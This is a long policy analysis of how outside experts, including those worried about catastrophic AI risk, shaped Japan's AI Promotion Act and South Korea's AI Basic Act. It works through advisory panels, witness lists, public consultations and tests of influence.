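# How outside AI safety experts have influenced the AI laws of Japan and South Korea

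## The two laws, the experts and how to judge influence

Japan and South Korea each have one general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology in May 2025. The law, usually called the AI Promotion Act, sets out principles and tasks for the government and contains no fines. South Korea's National Assembly passed its Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, usually called the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. It took effect on 22 January 2026 and combines support for the AI industry with legal duties for some companies and modest fines. Both governments presented their law mainly as a way to make national industry more competitive.

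Some researchers worry about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause mass harm through misuse or because people lose control of it. Many of the people who study this risk work in universities, nonprofits and companies rather than for the state. The statutes do not record who proposed what, so it is hard to tell from them how far these outside safety experts shaped the two laws. This section first covers what the laws contain and what they leave for officials to decide later.

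### Japan's AI Promotion Act

The Act has 28 articles and a few supplementary provisions. In the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), Article 3 says policy should aim to keep the ability to research and develop AI in Japan and to raise the international competitiveness of the industries around it. The article also cites national security as a reason the technology matters. Its fourth paragraph lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as harms, along with a catch-all for other damage to citizens' daily lives and rights. It prescribes transparency and "other necessary measures" in response. The Act does not mention loss of control over AI, but the catch-all is broad enough for a government to apply it to that risk.

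Most of the remaining articles set up institutions and procedures. Articles 19 to 24 create an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, with every other minister as a member. The headquarters drafts an AI Basic Plan, the government's programme for AI policy, which the prime minister submits to the cabinet for a decision. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16 it must follow trends in AI, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed citizens' rights, and give guidance and advice based on what it finds. This power to investigate is weak, because the article includes no right to enter premises or demand documents, and the cases it singles out for analysis are those in which rights have already been infringed.

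Sources differ on whether Japan's AI Promotion Act requires companies to cooperate with the government. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, describes a non-binding duty to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. In the official translation of Article 7, however, businesses are to endeavour to make active use of AI, but they "must cooperate" with the state's measures. The Cabinet Office used the same strong form in its Japanese summary of the bill. The difference may never matter in court, because the Act sets no penalty for refusing. Publicity is a more likely sanction. The Future of Privacy Forum cites Japanese press reports that the government could probably name companies responsible for serious infringements.

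The wording of Article 7 does matter for anyone hoping to shape policy. The Act contains very little on safety and leaves the details to the Basic Plan and the guidelines. If an outsider gets a sentence into one of those documents, companies are legally expected to go along with it. Yet the Act gives outsiders no seat at the headquarters, which consists only of ministers. Article 25 merely lets the headquarters ask other people for cooperation when it finds this "particularly necessary". The role and membership of the expert panel that now advises the headquarters therefore depend on government decisions. Outsiders have another opening because the supplementary provisions oblige the government to review the Act in the light of international trends and social change, though they set no date for the review.

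### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The first article of the Korean law lists competitiveness among several aims. In the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the purpose is to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life "while strengthening national competitiveness". The later chapters focus more on industry. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's official list of articles (2026) has seventeen on technology and industrial support, including training data, help for small firms, AI clusters and data centres, compared with ten on ethics and trustworthiness. According to Asia Business Daily, the support extends to procurement: public bodies should give AI products priority, and an official whose purchase loses money is not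 liable unless he or she acted with intent or gross negligence.

Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* sets out, article by article, several layers of duties on companies. The broadest is transparency, under Article 31. Companies must tell users in advance when a product runs on high-impact AI or on generative AI, which produces text, sound or images. They must also label generated output as AI-generated, and mark realistic fakes so that users can clearly recognise them.

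The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights and that operate in listed fields: energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, loans, transport, public services and school assessment. A company must determine for itself whether its system is high-impact and may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm (Article 33). If it is, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, protection for users, human oversight and records. Under Article 35, companies need only try to assess the system's effects on basic rights, but they have an incentive to do so because public bodies are to prefer products that have been assessed.

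Article 32 comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It applies to models whose training computation exceeds a threshold set by presidential enforcement decree. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. In a legal commentary of February 2025, Kang compared the article's scope to that of SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill on the largest AI models. The comparison is fair for the systems covered, but the article's force is a separate question, for which the order of steps is important.

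DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists three breaches that Article 43 punishes with fines of up to 30 million won (about 21,000 US dollars): failing to give users advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative where a foreign company needs one, and disobeying a corrective order. A breach of Article 32, which covers the risks of very large models, is not on the list. If a developer neglects those risks, the ministry must learn of it, investigate, and order the company to stop or correct the breach, and it can impose a fine only if the company disobeys. A company that fails to tell users they are talking to a chatbot can be fined straight away. The top fines in the European Union's AI Act, by comparison, are 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Korean Act also bans no use of AI outright, and it exempts systems built solely for defence or national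 security.

Even these fines are on hold, because the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year when it published its draft decree in November 2025. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported in January 2026 that the ministry would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. A duty to manage risks in advance is much less useful if the ministry investigates only after serious harm. The duty still gives the ministry a legal basis for demanding reports, which the Japanese government lacks.

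The Korean law gives outsiders more formal room than the Japanese one. The president chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, whose members include ministers and private-sector experts, and the Act also provides for expert standing committees. The committee may add to the safety measures that Article 34 requires for high-impact AI. Article 27 provides for a set of ethics principles, which the government issued in August 2026. The opening passage of those principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), lists concerns about overdependence on AI, weakened human autonomy, fair pay for creators, changes in work and disinformation. Under the heading of humanity as a whole, it covers resources, the environment and future generations, and it does not mention loss of control.

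### The two safety institutes and the order of events

Each country also has an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that evaluates the risks of AI. Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations founded Japan's institute, J-AISI, in February 2024, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Its job is to support the government's work on AI safety, gather information and take part in international efforts. The AI Promotion Act, which came more than a year later, does not mention J-AISI, so nothing in that law fixes the institute's tasks or guarantees its survival.

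Korea AISI has a firmer legal basis because Article 12 of the AI Basic Act provides for it, but the plan for it is older than the Act. Yoo, Noh and colleagues, at a South Korean institute for software policy, trace the idea to the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted in November 2023. Britain, the United States and Japan set up institutes, and the South Korean government made its plan official at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both institutes therefore owe much to diplomacy, whatever domestic researchers may have wanted. Their staff work for the state and do not count as outside experts, but outside experts can talk to them.

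Japan's bill moved much faster than South Korea's. The Japanese cabinet approved the bill (EU-Japan Centre, *Japanese policy and regulatory developments*, 2025) three months before the upper house passed it (MLex, *Japan parliament enacts first new AI law*, 2025). South Korean legislators discussed AI bills for more than four years before merging 19 of them into one (OECD, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

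| Date | Country | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | South Korea | First AI bill reaches the National Assembly | OECD |
| February 2024 | Japan | Ministries and state bodies found J-AISI | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | South Korea | Government makes its plan for Korea AISI official | Yoo and colleagues |
| 26 December 2024 | South Korea | National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act | OECD |
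| 28 February 2025 | Japan | Cabinet approves the bill | EU-Japan Centre |
| 28 May 2025 | Japan | Upper house passes the AI Promotion Act | MLex |
| 4 June 2025 | Japan | First parts of the Act take effect | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| 1 September 2025 | Japan | Whole Act in force; headquarters begins work | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| 12 November 2025 | South Korea | Ministry opens its draft enforcement decree to comment | Ministry of Science and ICT |
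| 19 December 2025 | Japan | Headquarters adopts its guideline on appropriate AI development and use | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea | Act and enforcement decree take effect | DLA Piper |
| 21 August 2026 | South Korea | Government issues its AI Ethics Principles | South Korean government |

Japan's bill passed in three months, which gave outside experts little time to change it in parliament. Their best chances to influence the law came earlier, in the study group that prepared the bill, and after it passed. Experts had more chances in South Korea, including an important late one to shape the enforcement decree, which had to set the compute threshold.

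### The case for competitiveness

The Japanese government made its case for the AI bill in a one-page Cabinet Office summary, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, which opens by stating that Japan lags behind in developing and using AI. Japan ranked twelfth in the world for private investment in AI in 2023, with about $0.7 billion, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. Only 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. Among companies, 47% in Japan used it at work, compared with 85% in the United States and 84% in China.

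These figures appear alongside a 2023 KPMG survey, in which just 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules and laws made AI safe to use and 77% thought AI needed regulation, the highest share of the four countries shown. The Cabinet Office concluded from all this that Japan needed a new law, in addition to its criminal code and industry-specific rules, to promote innovation and deal with risks at the same time. The stated goal was for Japan to become the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

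The 77% figure is surprising given how lightly the law regulates. The survey result as the Cabinet Office presented it doesn't show what kind of regulation people had in mind, and the government was free to respond with principles and guidelines. The figure still matters for judging influence, because a cabinet that cites public unease as a reason to legislate has its own motive for putting some safety language into the law, whether or not a researcher asked for it.

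The South Korean government also made its case in terms of international rank. On the day the Act passed, the minister welcomed it as a foundation for strengthening national AI competitiveness, in the Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024). The National AI Strategy Committee's action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), describes AI as the key means of returning the economy to growth and sets the goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers. Its twelve strategic areas include computing infrastructure, talent, culture, defence and regulatory innovation, but none has safety in its title.

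Observers read the Act similarly. Yang (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study of the Act and social security, sees the Act as a mixture of the European approach, which stresses basic rights, and the American one, which promotes industry, with somewhat more weight on the American. In both countries, this emphasis on industry was awkward for experts on catastrophic risk, who had to ask for safeguards in laws whose sponsors measured success by investment and adoption, or argue that safeguards would help with both.

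### Three kinds of outsider

The experts whom governments say they consulted want quite different things. Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk focus on the most capable models. They typically ask for tests of dangerous abilities before release, reporting of serious incidents, and public money for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Their concern had reached official circles in South Korea by 2024. Yoo and colleagues noted that even AI experts in industry and universities were warning that a rapid advance to superintelligence could end in loss of control and threaten human existence. Researchers with this concern would look first to Article 32 of the Korean Act. The Japanese Act has no equivalent, so in Japan they would look to the Basic Plan and the guidelines instead.

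Rights and consumer groups focus first on people whom AI already affects, such as rejected job applicants, patients and victims of deepfakes. They care most about the high-impact category, labels and remedies. Lee (2025) reported in *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* that when South Korea published its draft decree, civil society groups called the resulting regulation "virtually non-existent", while some in industry complained that it would hurt competitiveness. Both kinds of critic count as outsiders, so a ministry that moved towards either could truthfully claim to have listened to outside critics.

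Lawyers and engineers who work on AI governance for industry want rules that a company can apply, and often fewer of them. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a technology policy institute in Washington, urged the National Assembly to narrow the definition of an AI system so that duties would apply only to systems that pose new governance problems. Three months after the Act passed, 65 AI experts formed a committee to study amendments to its scope, duties and sanctions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. Choi Kyoungjin, a professor at Gachon University and president of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, raised a lawyer's objection in Financial News (2026): "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation". Choi's main example was the definition of high-impact AI.

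Choi's case also shows that job titles are a poor guide to what experts want. A professor may speak for any of these concerns, and an engineer at an AI company may worry about catastrophic risk. It is better to group people by what they ask for, although their requests sometimes overlap. A clear definition helps both the victim of a bad decision and the company's lawyer, and tougher enforcement would please both rights groups and safety researchers. But a label on a generated picture does nothing about a model that could help someone make a weapon, so counting that label as a success for "safety experts" would credit researchers on catastrophic risk with a consumer protection rule.

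### Access, uptake and cause

Showing that an expert influenced a law takes three tests: access, uptake and cause. Access means that the people who wrote the text heard the expert, through a seat on a panel, testimony, a written comment or a private meeting. Uptake means that the text then changed in the direction the expert had asked for, which one can check only by comparing versions from before and after. Cause means that the text would not have changed that way without the expert, and it is the hardest to establish.

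Neither an expert's access to a ministry nor a bill that matches her advice proves that she influenced the law. Suppose a researcher on a ministry panel asks at all eight meetings for compulsory testing of models that could help someone build a biological weapon. The minutes record her request and the press release thanks her by name, but the bill doesn't mention testing and would have been the same without her. Even if the bill did require the tests, the clause might have been taken from an international code of conduct and included in a draft written before the panel first met.

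Access is the easiest of the three to document, so official accounts report a lot of it. South Korea's Strategy Committee, for example, counted about a hundred meetings in the three months after its launch. That figure is evidence of hard work, but it does not show whose proposals changed the text.

Expert advice is only one possible explanation for the content of the two laws. International commitments are another, and in Japan they have legal weight because Article 13 ties the guidelines to international norms. So are public opinion, as the Cabinet Office's figures suggest, and pressure from industry. Events abroad can also push a government towards stricter or lighter rules. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act* says that in early 2024 the Japanese government signalled a preference for strong regulation, in step with developments elsewhere. The law that came out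 a year later had no penalties. Companies that had wanted a light law got one, but this alone does not prove that their lobbying produced it. Similarly, a safety researcher's favourite phrase can turn up in a government plan without the researcher having influenced it. The best evidence of influence is a request that nobody else was making, followed by a change in wording that officials trace to it.

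Failures to influence a law need to be judged just as carefully. If a law has no rule on dangerous models, officials may have heard the case for one and rejected it, or nobody may have made the case to them.

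## Japan's study group and the expert panel that followed it

The Japanese government decided most of the AI Promotion Act's contents before the bill reached the Diet, with the help of two advisory bodies. The AI Strategy Council, which began work in May 2023, gave ministers general advice on AI. In July 2024 the government set up the AI Institutional Study Group under the council to consider whether Japan needed an AI law and what it should contain. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired both.

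Some of these advisers had already thought about rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In February 2024, lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Jun Okada, Hitotsubashi University law professor Naoto Ikegai, and colleagues wrote *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a draft on legal governance, for an AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. They compared European, American and Chinese moves to regulate frontier models and asked whether Japan needed such rules too. Okada sat on the council, and Tonomura and Ikegai joined the study group.

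The two bodies first met jointly on 2 August 2024, for 40 minutes, according to the meeting's minutes. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave them four principles: deal with risk while promoting innovation, keep the rules flexible, stay compatible with international norms, and have the government buy and use AI properly. He added that guidelines would be the base, with further measures depending on the size of the risk, so the study group had a preferred answer before it heard any witnesses.

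### Fourteen members and fifteen witnesses

The two bodies approved the interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025. It lists the study group's 14 members. Five came from companies or business associations, including Fujitsu, the telecoms group NTT and Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Four worked at universities and two were practising lawyers. The other three came from an association of consumer advisers, the Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI (an international body) and J-AISI, whose head, Akiko Murakami, was the study group's deputy chair.

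Matsuo counts as an academic member but also chaired the Japan Deep Learning Association, whose executive director also sat on the study group. In the papers that members submitted at the start, the association called itself an industry body that aims to raise Japan's industrial competitiveness. The line between academic and business members is therefore less clear than the list suggests, though this doesn't show that Matsuo put industry first.

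Several people at the study group's meetings knew a good deal about the harms of AI. Susumu Hirano of Chuo University had written a book on robot law and helped draft the OECD's AI principles. Fumiko Kudo worked at an Osaka University centre on technology and society. Arisa Ema, who studies AI governance at the University of Tokyo, belonged to the council and attended some of the meetings. They were mainly interested in fairness, accountability and how institutions use AI.

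The study group heard 15 witnesses at three sessions in August and September 2024. Nine were companies: Google, Microsoft, Meta, NTT, the bank SMBC, the delivery firm Yamato, the education company Benesse, and the AI developers ABEJA and Preferred Networks. The others were two professors, a lawyer, the city of Kobe, a network of AI research institutes and a committee on technical standards. The witness list includes no group working on catastrophic risk or AI alignment, no trade union and no human rights organisation. According to the minutes, Google, Microsoft, Meta and three other witnesses all appeared in a single 140-minute session on 12 September. The minutes do not list Yuka Kakinuma, the consumer advisers' representative, as present.

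The government already had contact with an alignment researcher it could have called as a witness. Koichi Takahashi of the research institute RIKEN, who heads Japan's AI Alignment Network, had advised the communications ministry as early as 2016 and appears on the March 2025 list of its council of AI advisers. Hirano was the council's vice-chair, and Osamu Sudo, one of the study group's witnesses, chaired it. It is unclear whether anyone proposed Takahashi as a witness. By November 2025, Takahashi's name no longer appeared in its expected place on the ministry's updated list, which follows Japanese syllabic order.

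### The risk without a law

The study group discussed severe risks in its interim report. In the introduction, it mentioned that AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. It later noted the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do a wide range of tasks as well as people, will appear one day.

A table in the document lists 14 risks, with an example of each and the main laws that apply. It lists the Copyright Act for copyright infringement, and the Road Transport Vehicle Act and product liability law for a malfunctioning self-driving car. The last row is the "concern that AGI becomes uncontrollable". Its example is social disruption caused by people losing control of AGI, and the entry for applicable laws is "none".

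In the December 2024 draft, two of the listed risks, AGI and harm from interaction between people and AI, had no corresponding law. The example given for the second was someone who becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI, loses hope and commits suicide. By February the Cabinet Office had listed the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures for that risk, which left AGI as the only one without a law. The list does not include weapons of mass destruction, although the introduction mentions them.

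A separate part of the report covers risks to life and bodily safety, systemic risk and national security. Its recommendations are cautious:

- **Life and bodily safety:** The ministries responsible for medical devices, vehicles and essential services should go on using existing laws and guidelines. If new risks emerge that these cannot handle, the government should consider changing the rules or making new ones.
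- **Systemic risk:** Many linked AI systems may one day support society, and unexpected behaviour by them could cause widespread disruption. The report calls it important to deal with this "appropriately", without specifying how.
- **National security:** The ministries concerned should consider what further measures they need against the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

"Systemic risk" means something different here than in the EU's AI Act. The Act applies the term to very capable general-purpose models, and a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The Japanese definition refers to one system's failure spreading to others. It would cover a breakdown in a network of AI-run services but fits poorly with a single model that helps someone make a weapon.

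The study group also had doubts about compute thresholds, such as the European one of 10^25 operations and the American one of 10^26, because developers were now making high-performing models that did not depend on scale. It wanted more thought about which features of a model should count. This technical objection is reasonable, and it also applies to the threshold that South Korea later adopted. But an objection to one way of identifying dangerous models does not justify having no rule for them, and the study group did not propose another way.

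The study group wrote in its report that if Japan ever regulates AI, it should consider how the rules apply to people who build a badly behaved AI as part of legitimate safety research. Safety researchers would have welcomed this, because they sometimes train a model to misbehave so that they can test ways of detecting or correcting it. The sentence was already in the December draft, and the published papers do not show who suggested it.

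### What the members said, and what changed

The published minutes refer to speakers only as "member", so readers cannot tell what Ema, Murakami or Ikegai said about the draft. However, four members submitted signed papers for the December meeting, which make their contributions easier to trace.

The clearest case is Hirano's paper, in which Hirano argued that software cannot reliably judge a job applicant's character or emotions from a face or voice, and that Japanese employers were using such tools anyway. Hirano wanted the government to check whether employers were obeying existing law, and to consider limits on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. In a talk the following March, *AI法案とAI制度研究会*, Hirano (2025) set this concern beside the matching passage of the interim report, where the study group named "inappropriate" AI screening of job seekers as a worry and asked the government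 to find out what was happening. Hirano then highlighted the bill's articles on improper use, above all Article 16, which also uses the word "inappropriate".

It is unclear how much of this was due to Hirano. The passage on job seekers was already in the draft that officials presented on 26 December, so Hirano's paper of that date cannot be its source. However, Hirano had also submitted a paper at the first meeting and may have spoken to officials in between. A footnote in the interim report also cites two cases that appear in Hirano's slides: a Michigan system that wrongly accused about 20,000 people of benefit fraud and a Houston system used in dismissing teachers. Both cases are well known, so the overlap is suggestive at best. Even if the passage was due to Hirano, it contained only a promise to investigate and none of the limits on emotion recognition.

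Kudo's paper on public procurement described how Canada, Britain and California guide officials who buy AI, and mentioned in passing that the American government saw a link between procurement and the risk of weapons of mass destruction. The interim report recommends procurement guidelines and uses some of the same foreign examples. The Digital Agency issued such a guideline on 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed. Kishida had named procurement as one of the four principles at the outset, so Kudo more likely helped add detail to an existing plan than create it.

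Yuko Harayama, head of the Global Partnership's Tokyo centre, explained the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy. The convention requires states to assess risks and decide whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. Her list of the countries that had signed it in September 2024 ended with "Japan?". The interim report mentions the convention, but the bill contains no power to suspend or ban a use of AI.

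The interim report gave business most of what it wanted. Miho Naganuma, who represented Keidanren, presented a survey of its members from August and September 2024. They wanted hard law only where existing law could not cover a risk. The interim report likewise limits legal regulation to matters that companies cannot be expected to handle voluntarily. At the joint meeting of 26 December, a member whose points closely follow Naganuma's paper praised the draft for reflecting these ideas and for giving companies "ample consideration". Kishida had preferred guidelines since before the survey, though, so Keidanren may have been arguing for an approach the government already favoured.

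Only one recorded comment on the December draft mentioned AGI. According to the study group's minutes, a member accepted that existing laws might not cover some problems of AGI, then immediately turned to foreign court cases over whether chatbots had caused suicide or violence. In the revised table, officials added a law addressing suicide but left the AGI row unchanged. They attributed that addition to public comments on the draft, though the member's remark may also have contributed.

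Two other remarks by unnamed members would have suited people worried about catastrophic risk. In December one asked for civil society to be involved, and in February another argued that the state's duty to protect life and property can outweigh short-term innovation. Neither led to a visible change. At the joint meeting of 4 February, officials said that the substance was the same and listed their revisions, which included news of a policy change in Washington, examples of what the guidelines might contain and a line on digital skills. A comparison of the two versions supports their claim on severe risk, since the recommendations on life, systemic risk and national security did not change. But the final version added a reference to human rights and privacy, and a wish for the new system to rest on "human-centred values".

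Nobody whose comments appear in the December or February minutes asked for compulsory tests or reports for the most capable models. Three of the advisers had compared foreign rules of this kind less than a year before, so they probably knew of the option. Matsuo came closest on 26 December, calling for guidelines covering large general-purpose models and for the government to track what the main developers were doing.

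### A bill already in the making

The timetable left members little room to change the text. After its last hearing on 12 September, the study group did not meet for 15 weeks while officials prepared the draft. On 26 December, members commented on it from 8:30 to 9:30 a.m. At 10:00 they joined the council and ministers at the prime minister's office, where they approved it without objection by 10:30. At that meeting, Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba, told ministers to prepare a bill in line with the draft. By early afternoon, Jiji Press (2024) had reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* that the bill could go to the Diet in the next year's ordinary session.

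Officials began drafting the bill before the study group finished its report. A Cabinet Office outline from December 2024, which a lawyer has put online, already includes the later Act's main principles, basic plan and ministerial headquarters. In January 2025 the Cabinet Office prepared an article-by-article briefing for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. The drafting was far enough along by 20 January that officials were explaining, in a paper of that date, why they used "for" in some clauses and "concerning" in others. The public could still comment on the study group's interim report until 23 January. The group approved its final report on 4 February, and the cabinet approved the bill on 28 February.

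One member has described how the report fed into the bill. Fukuoka (2025), in *AI新法を読み解く*, a newsletter for the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, listed five recommendations that the bill reflects:

- stronger central leadership and a strategy
- transparency and proper conduct throughout an AI system's life
- safety evaluation and certification
- government investigation of serious incidents
- government use and procurement of AI

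The part of the report on life, systemic risk and national security is missing from the list because it did not recommend new legislation. The interim report described J-AISI as a hub for knowledge on AI safety that would support the new headquarters, but the bill left it out.

The bill also narrowed one recommendation. The study group wanted the government to establish the facts both when a serious problem had occurred and when one was highly likely to occur, but Article 16 explicitly mentions only harm that has already happened. Its general wording on "other" research may still let the government examine a dangerous model before it does harm.

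Fukuoka defended the lack of penalties by arguing that AI has too many uses for a single set of sanctions. In Fukuoka's view, medical AI belongs under the law on medical devices and self-driving cars under the law on vehicles, where regulators can weigh the interests involved more precisely. Fukuoka conceded that some of these laws had not yet been updated for AI. The argument is good for most of the 14 risks in the study group's table, but it fails for loss of control over AGI, for which the table lists no existing law. A member had told the December meeting that the new act would fill the gaps left by existing law, and the study group had itself identified this one. But the bill offered only guidelines, information-gathering and a duty to cooperate that Fukuoka regards as largely symbolic.

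The study group may have thought in early 2025 that AGI was too speculative to legislate for, though it did recommend that the government keep reviewing the system as new risks appeared. But Japanese officials had considered human control of AI years earlier. Hirano's slides include eight draft principles that Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister, presented to other G7 ministers in 2016, one of which was that humans should be able to control AI systems.

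### The expert panel of 2025

On 2 June 2025, five days after the Act passed, Ishiba told the AI Strategy Council that a new body of experts would advise the headquarters. According to the minutes of the council's fourteenth meeting, he also asked the council's members to help with it. The September 2025 membership list has 16 names.

| Affiliation | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies (7) | Ren Ito (Sakana AI), Hiroaki Kitano (Sony Group), Masaya Mori (Hakuhodo DY), Miho Naganuma (NEC), Yosuke Okada (ABEJA), Yohei Sadoshima (Cork), Kunihiro Tanaka (Sakura Internet) |
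| Universities (5) | Yutaka Matsuo (chair), Arisa Ema and Yoshihiro Kawahara (University of Tokyo), Naoto Ikegai (Hitotsubashi University), Shinichi Yamaguchi (International University of Japan) |
| Law firms (2) | Shinnosuke Fukuoka, Jun Okada |
| State or international bodies (2) | Akiko Murakami (J-AISI), Yuko Harayama (Global Partnership on AI) |

The members from companies cover much of the AI business. Sakana AI and ABEJA develop AI, Sakura Internet runs data centres, NEC and Sony make and use AI, Hakuhodo DY is an advertising group, and Cork represents manga artists and writers. Among the academics, Matsuo and Kawahara are engineers, Ikegai is a lawyer, Ema works on governance, and Yamaguchi works on online information.

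Judging by their positions and known work, none of the 16 members works mainly on catastrophic risk. Murakami comes closest, but heads J-AISI and so works for the state.

Thirteen of the panel's 16 members came from the earlier bodies: all eight members of the AI Strategy Council and five from the study group. The three newcomers, Ito, Mori and Yosuke Okada, all work for companies, and Okada's firm ABEJA had been a witness in 2024. Eight members of the study group did not get a seat, including several business representatives as well as Hirano, Kudo and Kakinuma. The panel therefore has no consumer representative and lacks the member whose concerns about harm were most clearly reflected in the interim report, even though the Diet had asked for a diverse panel.

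### The case for and against such panels

The best argument for making law this way is speed. The cabinet approved the bill less than seven months after the study group first met. The group's members also knew how AI works in practice. Lawyers could say which existing laws applied, and witnesses from a bank and a delivery company could explain how they used the technology. A law drafted without such people might well have contained duties that no company could carry out.

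Familiar advisers may also help a weak law work better. At the June meeting, an unnamed member argued that the absence of penalties could be a strength. The member said that regulators often hesitate to use harsh powers in unclear cases, but that under the new Act both regulators and companies could raise problems early without fear. This is plausible for a company that makes a hiring tool and wants to keep its customers, but less so for a developer that stands to lose its lead over rivals by reporting a dangerous ability it found in a new model.

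However, the government chooses the members of such a panel, and its officials write the drafts. A concern that no member raises therefore has to reach the text some other way. Hirano's experience suggests that a persistent member can at least get a problem into the report, along with a request for action on it. The report also mentions loss of control, but includes no request for action on it.

The members also had little time. On the morning of 26 December, the 21 members of the council and study group had an hour to discuss the draft. That is less than three minutes each, before subtracting the time officials took to present the text. The two joint meetings at which they approved the draft and the final report lasted 30 minutes each and included speeches by ministers. In all, the members spent two hours in formal meetings on the document that became the basis of the law. They may have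 said more to officials in private, but outsiders could not see or respond to those comments.

The June meeting shows the kind of advice this produces. The minister in charge, Minoru Kiuchi, had asked the council what humanity, or the Japanese people, should protect as AI advanced. Five members attended, but Ema was absent. They discussed disinformation and elections, the rights of manga artists, the shortage of workers and Japan's chance to compete more aggressively in robotics. According to the published summary, nobody mentioned losing control of AI.

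## Japan's public consultations from 2025 to 2026

The study group chose its own witnesses, but anyone could comment on its draft report in a public consultation that the Cabinet Office ran over the New Year of 2025. Once the AI Promotion Act was in force, the Cabinet Office ran four more consultations, on the AI Basic Plan and on the guideline for appropriate AI development and use. Written comments were the easiest way for safety researchers without a seat on a panel to reach the officials drafting these texts.

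| Text | Dates | Days | Comments | By individuals | By organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft interim report | 27 December 2024 – 23 January 2025 | 28 | 4,557 | 4,217 | 340 |
| Outline of the Basic Plan | 21–27 November 2025 | 7 | 603 | 432 | 171 |
| Outline of the guideline | 21–27 November 2025 | 7 | 352 | 298 | 54 |
| Draft guideline | 5–11 December 2025 | 7 | 377 | 308 | 69 |
| Draft of the revised Basic Plan | 19–23 June 2026 | 5 | 8,774 | 8,621 | 153 |

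The five rounds drew 14,663 comments in total. Each point counted as a separate comment, so one sender could account for many. In the first round, 1,868 individuals averaged a little over two comments each, and 38 organisations averaged about nine. After every round, officials published the totals and a selection of comments with their replies.

### Who commented on the interim report

The Cabinet Office's summary of the first round names all 38 organisations. Twenty-three were companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, SoftBank, Fujitsu and some very small firms. Six were associations with an interest in data or technology, such as the Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA) and the AI Governance Association. Another six came from the music, film, animation and newspaper industries. The other three were an association of consumer advisers, the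 national body for patent attorneys, and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research institute.

None of the 38 focuses mainly on AI alignment or catastrophic risk. The AI Governance Association, whose name most suggests such a focus, commented on matters such as unclear legal terms, the Japanese title of a treaty and the burden of certification. It also asked officials to announce meetings in advance and let the public observe them, which would have helped all outsiders.

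Koichi Takahashi's AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese group, could have taken part. In slides from June 2025, Hayashi (2025) listed its members, including Ryota Kanai, who runs the AI company Araya. Hayashi argued that outsiders can do useful alignment work without knowing how an AGI works inside, citing OpenAI's invitation to outside researchers to test a model's safety before release. ALIGN is not on the list of 38, but its members may have commented as individuals, whom the Cabinet Office does not name.

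Severe risks seem to have received little attention, judging by the number of comments under each heading. The part of the draft on life and bodily safety, systemic risk and national security drew 55 of the 4,557 comments (about 1.2%), 48 from individuals and 7 from organisations. Adding the headings on safety evaluation (65 comments) and serious incidents (117) brings the total to 237, or 5.2%. The heading on existing laws and voluntary guidelines drew 1,016 comments, or 22%.

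However, the headings are only a rough guide to the comments' topics. The one published comment on losing control of AGI appears under the heading on existing laws. Most of the published comments under the heading on severe risks were about something else. Hitachi asked which services counted as essential, and one individual feared a flood of foreign fake news in wartime. Meta asked for a scientific definition of systemic risk, so that "unfounded concerns" would not hold back AI development. Another individual pointed out that the EU's AI Act uses the term in a different sense and asked the government to define it. Officials noted the point but did not revise the passage.

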